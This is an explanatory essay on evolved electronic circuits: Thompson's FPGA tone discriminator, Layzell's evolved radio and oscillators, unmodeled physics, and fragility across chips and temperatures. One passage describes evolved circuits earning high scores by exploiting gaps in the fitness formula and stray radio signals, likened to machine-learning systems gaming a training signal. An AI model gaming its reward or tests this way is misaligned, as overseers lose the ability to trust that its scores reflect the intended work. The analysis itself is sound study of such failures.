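2. The signals stay constant for the rest of the pulse, but some physical property of the chip changes slowly.
3. The input goes low and A starts to oscillate. How it oscillates in the first 100 nanoseconds depends on how far that property has changed.
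4. B and C turn this difference into a high or low output. C then holds the output, even while other parts of the circuit keep oscillating.

The behavior of B and C is understood in detail and has been reproduced in simulation. It depends on the exact delays along the connections from A to B and from A to C.

This also explained the role of the unconnected cells, which help set some sensitive delays. All of them are next to those connections or on their route. When Thompson and Layzell changed the delays in the simulation, the result resembled what happened on the chip when they interfered with the cells. The analysis doesn't establish whether the cells affect the delays through the power supply, electromagnetic coupling or something else.

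### What is still missing

The second step remains unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circuit activity of any kind, including glitches and the slow beats that two fast oscillations can produce together. They also ruled out metastability, in which a storage element stays balanced between 0 and 1 for longer than usual, and heat. A chip warms up when active and cools down when idle, often slowly, so its temperature could in principle have recorded the length of a pulse.

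Their best guess was a parasitic capacitance somewhere on the chip that slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. A rough calculation shows what this would take. A capacitance $C$ charging through a resistance $R$ changes over a time of about $RC$. If the stray capacitance is 10 femtofarads, a plausible size for a small piece of wiring, then a time of 100 microseconds requires

$$R \approx \frac{10^{-4}\ \text{s}}{10^{-14}\ \text{F}} = 10^{10}\ \text{ohms}$$

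This resistance is far higher than that of any intended connection on a chip, but a switched-off transistor still leaks a tiny current and can have a resistance of this order.

Thompson's temperature measurements are compatible with leakage. Heating the chip from 31°C to 43°C more than doubled the lowest frequency that gave a steady high output, from 4.5 kHz to more than 10.4 kHz. Logic gates get slightly slower as they warm up, which would have lowered that frequency, whereas leakage currents roughly double with every ten degrees. This evidence is circumstantial, since the feedback loops could also have magnified a much smaller change.

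### Why evolved circuits are hard to analyze

People give several reasons why evolved circuits resist analysis, and the tone circuit supports some of them much better than others.

The analysis found three parts of the circuit with roughly separate roles, although nothing in Thompson's encoding pushes evolution toward modules and the wiring looks like a tangle. Part A produces a difference that depends on pulse length, B and C convert it into a decision, and C stores the result. This decomposition explains most of the circuit, but it is incomplete because the parts depend on each other's exact delays and their dynamics mix for a short time after each pulse. Nobody could therefore replace part A with another circuit that does the same job, as an engineer can with an amplifier.

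The main obstacle to explaining the tone circuit was physics missing from the models. The logic diagram correctly predicted that the circuit would go still, and the simulation reproduced the last stage of the decision, but both failed where the circuit relied on an effect that neither included. More computing power would not have helped, because Thompson and Layzell didn't know what effect to add.

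Measuring the circuit could disturb it, but the researchers largely got around this problem. If a probe stopped the circuit working, they could observe the same loop at a different point, and they could measure power without rewiring the chip. Disturbance may still be one reason the last part of the explanation is missing. If the circuit stores the pulse length as charge on a tiny stray capacitance, connecting anything to that capacitance changes it.

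Davidson also mentions that there was no designer to ask. A designer could have saved him time by explaining what each part was for, but might not have been able to explain the timing mechanism if they had stumbled on an unknown capacitance. Evolution can, however, leave a complete series of earlier working versions, which human designers often throw away. Thompson had saved data during the run for later analysis, and comparing two ancestors of the circuit gave one of the best clues about the timing mechanism.

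### Reliability without a full explanation

Before the 1999 analysis, people who worried about using evolved circuits mostly discussed testing. Davidson quotes Harvey asking how acceptable an evolved part would be in a safety-critical system if nobody knew how it worked. Pierre Marchal of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology was less concerned, because engineers never test every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Both agreed that safety would have to come from exhaustive testing, and that a chip that passed under all likely conditions would be acceptable however it worked.

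Testing cannot easily rule out that a circuit will suddenly change its behavior after months of normal operation. Thompson and Layzell concluded that this was highly unlikely for the tone circuit, even though they didn't know its timing mechanism. Every time the input goes high, it forces parts A and B into the same fixed state, which happens 1,000 times a second with the slower tone and 10,000 times with the faster one. An odd pattern of activity in those loops can't build up over hours because the next pulse erases it.

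The argument has a small gap, because whatever records the length of the pulse isn't part of the logic state and the reset may not clear it. In principle, some effect of earlier pulses could carry over. A large carry-over would probably have shown up in the single-pulse experiments, but the circuit classified each pulse correctly even with only 200 nanoseconds of low input around it.

The reset also doesn't protect against the other source of long-term failure, changes in the chip or its surroundings. If leakage sets the timing, anything that alters the leakage will alter which tones the circuit can separate. An engineer could therefore reasonably refuse to use the circuit outside the laboratory, even while trusting it not to malfunction on its own.

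### Errors in popular accounts

Journalists made the circuit famous before Thompson and Layzell had finished analyzing it, and many later accounts still describe what people knew in 1997.

Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says there were 37 working cells. The figure probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output. But Thompson counts 32 cells in total. Taubes also includes the unconnected cells among the 32 and says that the voltage on the other 68 could be held constant. Holding an unconnected cell constant affected the circuit, so the unconnected cells can't be among the 68.

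Damn Interesting also states that disabling any one of the five unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson found that disabling one cell did severe damage, while disabling those in the top-left corner caused only minor faults. According to the 1999 analysis, clamping the unconnected cells caused occasional brief errors in the output.

The supposed physical cause has become more exotic over time. Damn Interesting says the unconnected cells most likely worked through "magnetic flux", and Hackaday's *on not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) adds "quantum weirdness". All transistors depend on quantum mechanics, but neither of Thompson's analyses found any sign of quantum effects beyond that. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) is more careful, attributing the effect to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling".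 But Thompson had offered this only as one possibility, and the paper omits the later finding that the cells matter because they influence delays.

Thompson and Layzell could describe most of the tone circuit's mechanism eight years before a Damn Interesting article claimed that no one had "the foggiest notion how it worked". That claim would have been fair in 1997.

The unconnected cells only adjust the delays that the circuit needs to read out its answer, though these accounts also tend to treat them as the key to how it works. The unsolved problem is how the chip keeps track of time for half a millisecond while none of its signals are changing.

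## Circuits that used their surroundings: the evolved radio and the oscillators

Layzell's test platform, the evolvable motherboard, let him measure the connections in an evolving circuit directly, which he could not do inside an FPGA. Some circuits that evolved on it relied on things outside the board, including an oscilloscope and radio signals from nearby computers.

### The evolvable motherboard

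The motherboard is a triangular grid of about 1,500 analog switches that connects up to six plug-in boards. These boards carry whatever parts the experimenter chooses, from single transistors to integrated circuits. The genotype determines which switches are closed, and a computer can set them all in less than a millisecond.

Random switch settings can short-circuit the power supply, and a switch burns out at currents above about 25 milliamps. Layzell therefore arranged the supply lines so that any short circuit passes through at least two switches. Each closed switch has a resistance of at least 50 ohms, so a 2.5-volt supply can drive at most 2.5 V / 100 Ω = 25 milliamps through them.

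This resistance also makes the switches part of the circuit. In an early experiment, Layzell started the search from a poor single-transistor NOT gate of his own design. After 470 generations the circuit was essentially the same, but its score had tripled. Most of the improvement came from connecting the transistor to 0 volts through every spare path on the grid, which lowered the resistance of the connection because the paths were in parallel. A diagram that draws closed switches as plain wires would not show why the score improved.

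### Oscillators without capacitors

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe the harder task of evolving a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and low frequencies need large component values. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them.

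A loop of logic gates is likely to oscillate, but a random network of transistors is not, because transistors amplify only at suitable voltages and currents, which random connections hardly ever provide. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillations, which gave the search no starting point. He then rewarded the amplitude of any output, even if it was just noise. Every circuit contains a little electrical noise, so a circuit that puts out a lot of it is probably amplifying it. That makes the circuit a useful step toward an oscillator, which is an amplifier that feeds some of its output back to its input.

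A frequency-to-voltage converter measured each candidate's output. After a 5-millisecond pause for the equipment to settle, the system took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds and calculated

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz} \end{cases}$$

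Here $a$ and $f$ are the average amplitude and frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among the 20 readings, and $k$ is the converter's constant, which turns 25 kHz into 3 volts. Every circuit gets credit for its amplitude, and a circuit above 60 Hz also gets a bonus for its frequency. The bonus is highest for a steady 25 kHz signal. A steady 20 kHz signal gets 80 percent of that maximum, and a signal whose highest frequency reading is twice its lowest loses half its bonus.

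The 60 Hz limit prevented circuits from earning the bonus by picking up mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain. Layzell had therefore foreseen that a circuit might receive a signal from its surroundings instead of generating one, but he guarded only against mains hum.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call these the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies. The FPGA oscillators in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) had met the target through aliasing, in which a fast signal looks slow because the readings are too far apart. For example, if we measure a 90 kHz signal 100,000 times a second, the readings repeat only 10,000 times a second. Layzell's converter avoided this problem by responding directly to the signal's frequency.

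Even with better access for probes, Bird and Layzell couldn't work out exactly how the successful oscillators kept time. They probed a typical one and found that it didn't combine two fast oscillations into a slow beat, as Thompson's simulated oscillator had. When they simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected on the board, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly play a part, but a probe can reach only their terminals, not the surrounding circuitry inside the chip. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent.

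### High scores without oscillation

In other runs, some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts and changed frequency rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals had to stay steady only for the 2 milliseconds while the system took its readings. Bird and Layzell don't say which part of a computer produced the signals, but power supplies and monitors of the time often operated at tens of kilohertz, so a source near the target frequency is plausible.

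To pick up radio signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input with very high impedance, so that the input draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial and led to an open switch, whose impedance is at least 100 megohms. A short aerial supplies very little current, but that current produces a larger voltage across a higher impedance. One nanoamp produces 0.1 volts across 100 megohms but only 10 microvolts across 10 kilohms.

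The best evidence for the high impedance is that many of the non-oscillating circuits responded to people. When someone brought a hand close, the steady part of the output voltage rose. It stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if they were electrically grounded. Electrometers, which measure electric charge, behave the same way. A low-impedance input would have drained the charge too quickly for this to happen.

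This test shows that the circuits could sense electric fields around the board, but not that nearby computers caused the high scores. Switching off those computers or shielding the board would have tested this more directly, but Bird and Layzell don't report doing either, and their wording is cautious. Still, their explanation accounts for the weak, unstable outputs and the high scores, and they had found a suitable aerial and input. "Radio" is a loose name, since they describe an amplifier with an aerial, not a receiver that can be tuned to a station.

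### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the switches

Layzell had already found a circuit that depended on laboratory equipment. It was another NOT gate, evolved from random genotypes with two transistors available. It scored about 133,000 out of 140,000, although it had no connection to the 0-volt supply line and so should not have worked. The current was reaching ground through the 10-megohm input resistance of the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. The gate did work in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor.

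The same gate scored almost as well when Layzell replaced its transistor board with others, so although it relied on an instrument outside the circuit, it did not depend on the quirks of particular transistors.

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) gives a similar example from Jason Lohn, who led NASA's evolvable hardware group at the Ames Research Center. Researchers sometimes ran an experiment with a faulty power wire by mistake, and many of the most promising circuits stopped working after the researchers repaired the wire.

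Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering. The circuits worked again when Layzell reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, so they did not depend on it. Disconnecting it had apparently caused a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage, which was enough to stop the oscillation.

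The reloaded circuit oscillated only if the computer set the switches in the original order, even though a different order produced the same final settings. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original sequence created. The genotype specified which switches to close but not in what order, so it did not fully describe the working circuit.

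Unlike the tone circuit, the oscillators had no input pulses to reset them, and they did not recover on their own after a disturbance stopped them.

### What counts as unmodeled physics

A physical effect is unmodeled in a given model if changing it would change what the device does and nothing in the model represents it. Engineers may still understand the effect well. They know the input resistance of an oscilloscope, for instance, and Layzell could explain the NOT gate once he added that resistance to his simulation. For the successful oscillators, adding the expected capacitances wasn't enough, so at least one important property was still missing or inaccurate.

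The effects can arise inside the device, in the test equipment or elsewhere in the room, and each location calls for a different check.

| Location | Examples | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | resistance of closed switches; charge left by the loading sequence | replace parts or load the switches in another order |
| Test equipment | oscilloscope providing a path to ground; faulty power wire | disconnect or replace the equipment |
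| Room | radio signals from computers; mains disturbance from a soldering iron | shield the board, isolate its power supply or move it |

Passing one of these checks is little evidence that a circuit will pass the others. The NOT gate still worked with different transistors but failed without the oscilloscope. Some behavior also depends on both the circuit and its surroundings. The soldering iron could stop an oscillator only because the oscillator relied on a fragile internal state, and the radio signals mattered only because the board had tracks that could receive them.

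### Why the radio scored well

The scoring formula did not require a circuit to generate its own signal, although Salon describes the radio circuit as having cheated. The experiment had two separate problems: the formula rewarded circuits that did not oscillate, and the laboratory contained a signal source that the experimenters had not accounted for.

Either problem can occur without the other. Whitley and colleagues evolved a pulse circuit with an unsteady frequency because their formula counted only how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second. The circuit kept its output high, with irregular dips, and each return from a dip counted as a pulse. It used no outside signal. The NOT gate, by contrast, performed the intended function almost perfectly, so its score was right, but it needed the oscilloscope.

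The radio depended on both the reward for noise and the outside signal. The reward for noise favored amplifiers before any circuit oscillated, and without it the search would probably not have found them. If the amplitude in the formula is in volts, a 50-millivolt output adds only 0.05 to the score, while a steady signal at the right frequency adds another 3. Most of a radio circuit's high score must then have come from its frequency. Without an outside signal, an amplifier would have had only irregular noise to amplify and would have scored much lower.

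The distinction affects how to fix the experiment. Requiring an output of at least 100 millivolts would have excluded the radio circuits Layzell observed, but an amplifier with more gain might have passed. Shielding the board would have blocked the radio signals but would not have stopped the formula from rewarding noise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in machine learning between gaming a training signal and breaking an environment's intended constraints.

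### Can a simulation produce a new kind of sensor?

Bird and Layzell were interested in the radio mainly as an example of how new senses evolve. In fish, the bone that corresponds to the small bones of the mammalian middle ear was first part of the gills, then supported the jaw, and later took on a role in hearing. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't reproduce this kind of change in practice.

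Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation's programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor. The programmer must also leave out most of the world to keep the computation manageable, and will include only what seems relevant. The possible interactions between sensors and surroundings are therefore fixed before the run begins. Evolution can choose among these interactions, but Bird and Layzell consider a sensor new only if the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which disturbances act as useful stimuli. They conclude that a new sensor requires a physical device made of parts that have no fixed roles and that respond to many kinds of stimuli.

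They know of only one earlier device that met these conditions, an electrochemical "ear" that the British cybernetics researcher Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe it as a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes. Iron threads grow between the electrodes where the most current flows. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it draws more current, while threads that carry none tend to dissolve. The total current is limited, so the threads compete for it.

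Pask rewarded the system by increasing its current, which allowed more growth but did not specify what should grow. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemical environment all affect the threads, so a network could come to respond to any of them if that brought more current. Pask reported growing a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with more training, could tell it from a 100 Hz one. The training took about half a day. He grew others that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

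The evidence for the ear is much weaker than for the oscillators. Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer described the first experiment more than 40 years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the system. Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. Beer also recalled hanging a microphone out of a window to pick up traffic noise, but his account doesn't make clear whether Pask fed the microphone's signal into the dish as an electric current, which would mean he had supplied part of the sense of hearing himself.

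Bird and Layzell's argument about simulation doesn't depend on the ear, however, and Taylor (2003) challenges it more directly in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*. He agrees that simulated organisms usually can't evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those the designer provided. But he blames this on the way such models are usually designed, with too rigid a separation between organism and environment, and he proposes a different design.

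Taylor, in *Redrawing the Boundary between Organism and Environment*, tested this idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Each genome could set cells only in a central area of the grid. In some tests, a small block of active cells appeared just outside this area, on the left or the right. The task was to cause activity in a distant region on the same side as the block, and to leave both distant regions quiet if there was no block. Taylor defined no sensor for the block and no means of reaching the distant regions. In every experiment, the system evolved organisms that performed the task well. Some launched a "glider," a pattern that travels across the grid.

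This shows that fixing the rules of a simulated world doesn't require listing every sensor in advance. It is an imperfect counterexample, though, because Taylor included genes that set a cell when one of its neighbors is in a particular state. Cells at the edge of the central area could apparently read the signal block directly this way, so he had provided a simple form of detection. Evolution still had to find which cells were worth detecting and how to send a response across the grid.

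The remaining disagreement is partly about what "new" means. Taylor discusses Peter Cariani's argument that purely computational devices cannot produce fundamental novelty because they can't change their own basic elements. Taylor accepts this for the rules of the simulated world but says that organisms can still develop new ways of using those rules. The evolved radio was likewise new only in how it used fixed rules, because the physics of copper tracks and transistors did not change during the experiment. The motherboard can therefore produce new sensors only if new uses of fixed rules count as new, and in that case a simulation can too.

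People who write a simulator's rules may not foresee everything those rules allow. Koza's group evolved simulated circuits that relied on impossibly high currents, which the simulator's developers presumably did not intend.

A narrower version of Bird and Layzell's argument is more convincing. A simulation of a particular circuit board can't show that the board will respond to a nearby computer unless it includes the computer's signals and a way for the board to receive them. Layzell thought of mains hum but not of radio signals at higher frequencies, so a simulation he wrote at the time would probably have left those signals out.

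## Why evolved circuits failed on other chips and at other temperatures

Two FPGAs of the same type never behave exactly alike, even with the same bitstream loaded. Manufacturing leaves small differences in silicon doping and metal track thickness, so delays and capacitances vary between chips and within each chip. Delays, capacitances and leakage currents also change with temperature.

Ordinary digital circuits contain the same differences, but the clock usually keeps them from affecting the output. If the logic between two registers needs 8 nanoseconds on a typical chip, the engineer might set the clock period to 10 nanoseconds. A chip that is 10 percent slower needs 8.8 nanoseconds and still gives the same answers. Errors appear only when the chip is more than 25 percent slower, and their onset is abrupt.

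An unclocked circuit has no such margin unless its structure happens to provide one. If it must measure time, it may be able to use only the delays and capacitances of its own components.

### A timer made of gates

Suppose a circuit has to tell 90-nanosecond pulses from 110-nanosecond ones. The start of each pulse travels down a chain of 20 gates, and when it reaches the end, the circuit checks whether the input is still high. If it is, the pulse was long. Each gate delays the signal by 5 nanoseconds, so the check happens after 100 nanoseconds, halfway between the two lengths.

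On a different chip, at a different temperature, the check happens after

$$T = N d\,(1+\varepsilon)(1+\alpha\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of gates, $d$ the original delay per gate, $\varepsilon$ how much slower the new chip is, $\alpha$ the fractional slowdown per degree and $\Delta\theta$ the change in temperature. If the new chip is 6 percent slower, the check happens at 106 nanoseconds and the circuit still works. If the original chip warms by 20 degrees and its gates slow by 0.2 percent per degree, the check happens at 104 nanoseconds, which is also fine. But if the slower chip warms by 20 degrees, then

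$$T = 20 \times 5\ \text{ns} \times 1.06 \times 1.04 \approx 110.2\ \text{ns}$$

By then even the longer pulse has ended, so the circuit classifies every pulse as short. It would have passed separate tests of the two changes.

Whether this drift matters depends on the task as much as on the circuit. If the pulses lasted 50 and 200 nanoseconds, the same chain would keep working until its delay had doubled. A clocked design would hardly drift, because quartz oscillators are typically accurate to about 0.01%. With a 100 MHz quartz clock, it could distinguish the original pulses by counting ticks, since one lasts 9 ticks and the other 11.

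Designers can also cancel drift by comparing two delays on the same chip, since both lengthen together. That doesn't work here because the pulses come from outside the chip and don't lengthen with its delays. The tone experiment had the same difficulty because Thompson had allowed no clock or external components, so the circuit's only time reference was the behavior of parts whose resistance, capacitance and delay all depend on temperature.

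### Heating, cooling and moving the tone circuit

During the evolutionary run, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2°C. To test the finished circuit outside that range, Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. He then measured the average output voltage for a range of input frequencies at each temperature.

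As the temperature changed, the response curve kept its general shape but moved along the frequency axis. At 43.0°C, the output for the faster tone dropped from 5 volts to 0 for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, the output for the slower tone occasionally pulsed to 5 volts when it should have stayed at 0. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population was exposed to during evolution.

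These observations imply a drift of at least 6 or 7 percent per degree, far more than in the chain of gates above. The table gives a rough check, assuming that the circuit's frequency limits double with every ten degrees, as leakage currents do. The limits at 31.2°C are measured, and the rest are calculated from them using that assumption. The two test tones were at 1.042 and 10.416 kHz.

| Case temperature | Steady 0 V below | Steady 5 V above | Observed behavior |
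|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5°C | 0.94 kHz | 2.6 kHz | slower tone slightly wrong |
| 26.2°C | 1.1 kHz | 3.2 kHz | both tones correct |
| 31.2°C | 1.6 kHz | 4.5 kHz | both tones correct |
| 36.2°C | 2.3 kHz | 6.4 kHz | both tones correct |
| 43.0°C | 3.6 kHz | 10.2 kHz | faster tone slightly wrong |

The assumption fits well except at 43.0°C, where it puts the faster tone 2 percent inside the limit, while in the real circuit the tone was just outside. This shows how the circuit could work across a ten-degree range and fail slightly beyond it without anything breaking, though it doesn't show that leakage is the cause. The limits moved steadily until one passed a test tone. Even at the two extremes, the tones could still have been told apart by the average output voltage.

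Thompson also loaded the final population into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where the circuit that had been the best lost about 7 percent of its score. The score depends on the average output voltage during each tone, so a 7 percent loss could mean that the output was right throughout one tone and wrong for 7 percent of the other.

Another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new region straight away. The members were near-copies of each other, so a small genetic difference that hardly mattered in the old region must have mattered in the new one. Thompson let evolution continue there, and perfect performance returned within 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing. The original circuit had needed thousands of generations. When he moved the new population back to the old region, its best member got worse, but another member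 worked perfectly.

The tone circuit was also worse at telling tones apart on a second chip of the same type, but it did not fail completely.

The tone circuit became less accurate when conditions changed, but the loss was small in every case for which Thompson gives details. Later accounts often make evolved circuits' dependence on their conditions sound absolute, which is too strong for the tone circuit. Whitley and colleagues, summarizing the early experiments, say that features of the surroundings such as temperature and humidity became prerequisites for a circuit's operation. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* speculates about evolving a circuit that works on one FPGA "and only in one place within it."

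### Swapped transistors

The oscillators that Layzell evolved on his motherboard drifted further. Bird and Layzell saw the frequency change by up to 30 percent after they swapped the transistors, so a 25 kHz oscillator could end up as low as 17.5 or as high as 32.5 kHz. A 30 percent change would cut the frequency bonus in the scoring formula from 3 to 2.1, assuming the new frequency was steady.

A drift this large isn't surprising for a circuit made of bare transistors. Two transistors with the same part number can easily differ in current gain by a factor of two, so engineers normally use resistors and feedback to minimize how much a circuit's behavior depends on the gain. The scoring formula didn't reward this, because every candidate ran with the same ten transistors.

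However, the oscillators still produced roughly the right frequency with new transistors, so they could still have been used where the signal didn't have to be within 1 percent of 25 kHz.

### Modern chips

Whitley and colleagues checked whether these effects also occur on newer FPGAs. They began with an oscillator they had designed by hand, so that evolution could not be responsible for any differences. It linked all 96 available logic blocks in sequence. They loaded the same bitstream onto four Lattice iCE40 chips at room temperature, let each chip reach its operating temperature and measured the oscillator's frequency.

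The four chips ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a difference of about 6 percent between the slowest and the fastest. If each cycle is one trip through all 96 blocks, a block takes about 1.1 nanoseconds, and the slowest and fastest chips differ by only 0.06 nanoseconds per block. A difference that small would not affect a normal digital design.

Some engineers use manufacturing differences to give each chip its own identity, a technique Elektor mentions called a physical unclonable function. One common version compares pairs of identically designed oscillators on a chip and records which of each pair is faster. The pattern of results differs between chips, and it is fairly stable with temperature because both oscillators in a pair slow down together as the chip warms.

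Because supposedly identical FPGAs vary, experimenters cannot save time by testing half the population on one chip and half on another, as the results would not be comparable. Whitley and colleagues list this among the obstacles that slow down their experiments.

The evolved pulse circuit fared much worse than the tone circuit when moved to other chips. On two chips of the same model it produced no measurable output, even on an oscilloscope, which would have shown pulses too small to trigger the counter. On a third chip it produced a signal with higher gain and at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz and varying by about 5 kHz either way.

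The circuit also failed on its original chip when the temperature changed. Heating the chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. The output returned to normal once the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed almost to its usual operating temperature.

A circuit can work on one chip and fail on another whose delays differ by only a few percent. Whitley and colleagues say that explaining this effect will take more work. The circuit may have been close to a threshold. An oscillation persists only if a small disturbance comes back at least as large after each trip around the feedback loop. If the loop multiplies the disturbance by 1.02, it grows about sevenfold in 100 trips. If another chip has 5 percent less gain, the factor is 0.97, and after 100 trips less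 than a twentieth of the disturbance remains. The tone circuit was less vulnerable to this kind of failure because each input pulse put it into a fixed state and restarted it.

This is the clearest case here of an evolved circuit failing completely on another chip, but it is one circuit from a run of only 100 generations. Its frequency was unstable even on the chip where it evolved. The test temperatures, 62°C and 7°C, were also much more extreme than Thompson's, so the results don't show that circuits on modern chips are more sensitive to heat than his was.

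More recent work uses the same kind of physics for harder tasks. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) evolved networks of lookup tables on a Xilinx Zynq FPGA, with 24 or 100 tables in the main experiments and 500 in some limited tests. The wiring between the tables was random and fixed, so evolution could change only the tables' contents. In one task, the network received a stream of bits, each lasting 0.16 microseconds, and had to output the same bits three places later. Within 250 generations, it did this without error. The network had no memory cells, so it held the bits in the capacitance and delays of the hardware.

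The researchers report no tests on a second chip or at other temperatures. Treating the network as a simple delay line gives a rough estimate of how much variation it could tolerate. A 6 percent change, like the difference between the fastest and slowest iCE40 chips, would shift a three-bit delay of 0.48 microseconds by 0.029 microseconds, or 18 percent of a bit. Averaging over each bit would still give the right answer. The researchers also got nearly perfect results with delays of up to seven or eight bits. At eight bits, a 6 percent change would shift the output by 48 percent of a bit, so almost half of each averaging period would contain the wrong value. The real network has many feedback loops, which could make it more sensitive than a delay line.

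In another task, a network of this kind classified images of handwritten digits, each reduced to 32 bits. Before evolution, it got about 31 percent right with a conventional classifier trained on its outputs. After evolution, it got almost 60 percent right with or without that classifier, so Norman-Tenazas and colleagues suggest dropping the classifier to save time and energy. That may make the system harder to move to another chip, because a classifier running on an ordinary computer would be easy to retrain for each new chip.

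### Fragile circuits that are well understood

The four iCE40 oscillators show that a circuit does not have to be evolved to be sensitive to the individual chip. Whitley and colleagues designed the circuit and knew what every block was for, but its frequency still varied by 6 percent. It would fail on most chips if used as a precise clock.

Analog circuits designed by engineers also have this problem. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters whose components differed slightly from their specification after manufacture. Evolution compensated by tuning the settings of individual filters until they behaved as intended, so manufacturers could use cheaper components and reject fewer filters.

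Evolved circuits can also be fragile without exploiting unmodeled physics. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on an AND gate evolved in simulation for 27°C. The gate gave a spurious response that grew steadily worse as the temperature rose toward 180°C. The simulator modeled the effects that caused this failure, but the gate had evolved only at 27°C.

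Understanding how a circuit works does not stop it from drifting. By 1996, Thompson had measured the tone circuit's drift but could not explain how the circuit kept time. The later analysis explained most of the mechanism, but the circuit still drifted as before. An engineer can use such an explanation to identify which changes to worry about. Without one, the engineer has to find the limits by testing, and may not think to test the condition that matters.

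### What selection did not reward

The usual explanation for the fragility of evolved circuits is that selection never rewarded them for working in conditions they did not meet. Suppose $P(g,c)$ is how well genotype $g$ performs in condition $c$, where a condition is a particular combination of chip, temperature, supply voltage and so on. If evolution tests candidates in a set of conditions $C$, selection acts on something like the average

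$$F(g) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} P(g,c)$$

The formula does not include performance in conditions outside $C$. Two circuits that do equally well inside $C$ get the same score, even if one works everywhere and the other fails after a small change in temperature. A mutation that turns the first circuit into the second is therefore neutral and can spread through the population by drift. Thompson reasoned similarly about temperature, writing that "no more could reasonably be expected" than for a circuit to work over the range present during evolution.

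If the argument is right, a circuit should tolerate the variation that occurred during its evolution, as the tone circuit did. Selection should also adapt a circuit to new conditions if evolution continues there, which fits the quick recovery in the other region of the chip. The argument explains why the oscillators were so sensitive to their transistors, which never changed during the run.

Bird and Layzell draw a parallel with biology, where organisms in very stable environments can exploit them efficiently by specializing, and general solutions appear only where conditions vary. The parallel also implies that specialists do better in their own niche than generalists. If that holds for circuits too, selection in unchanging conditions would favor fragile designs rather than merely tolerate them. The experiments here don't establish this, because nobody compared the tone circuit with an equally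 small circuit that was less sensitive to temperature.

The lack of a reward for robustness doesn't by itself predict failure, because a circuit can be robust without being rewarded for it. The tone circuit responded sensibly to frequencies that were not used during its evolution, and correctly to single pulses, although neither affected its score. The NOT gate that relied on an oscilloscope still scored almost as well with other transistor boards, which were also not used during its evolution. Digital circuits evolved under the usual clocking rules generally work on other chips without being rewarded for it, because the rules provide a margin for differences between chips.

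The lack of a reward for working on other chips or at other temperatures explains the failures only if most of the designs that pass the test depend on quantities that vary. This was almost inevitable in the tone experiment, because any circuit that solved the task without a clock or outside components had to measure time using the chip's own properties, which vary with temperature. The restrictions on the task therefore partly caused the drift, and a human designer working under them would have faced the same problem.

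The argument also can't be used to predict how large a failure will be. It applies equally to the tone circuit, which lost 7 percent in a new region of its chip, and to the pulse circuit, which failed completely on two other chips. That difference must come from how each circuit works. The argument does suggest enlarging $C$ as a remedy, for instance by testing every candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

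## Selecting for robustness, and evolving again when conditions change

After the tone experiment, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten FPGAs from separate production batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Another approach is to accept that a circuit will fail when conditions change, and to run the search again under the new conditions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this on chips heated to as much as 280°C.

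### One configuration on several chips

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, used five FPGAs instead of ten. He let the final population of the tone experiment evolve further, with the chips at the limits of the operating envelope. According to Gordon and Bentley, the envelope covered seven factors that affected the original circuit: temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. They report that some robustness evolved in four of the five cases (presumably chips).

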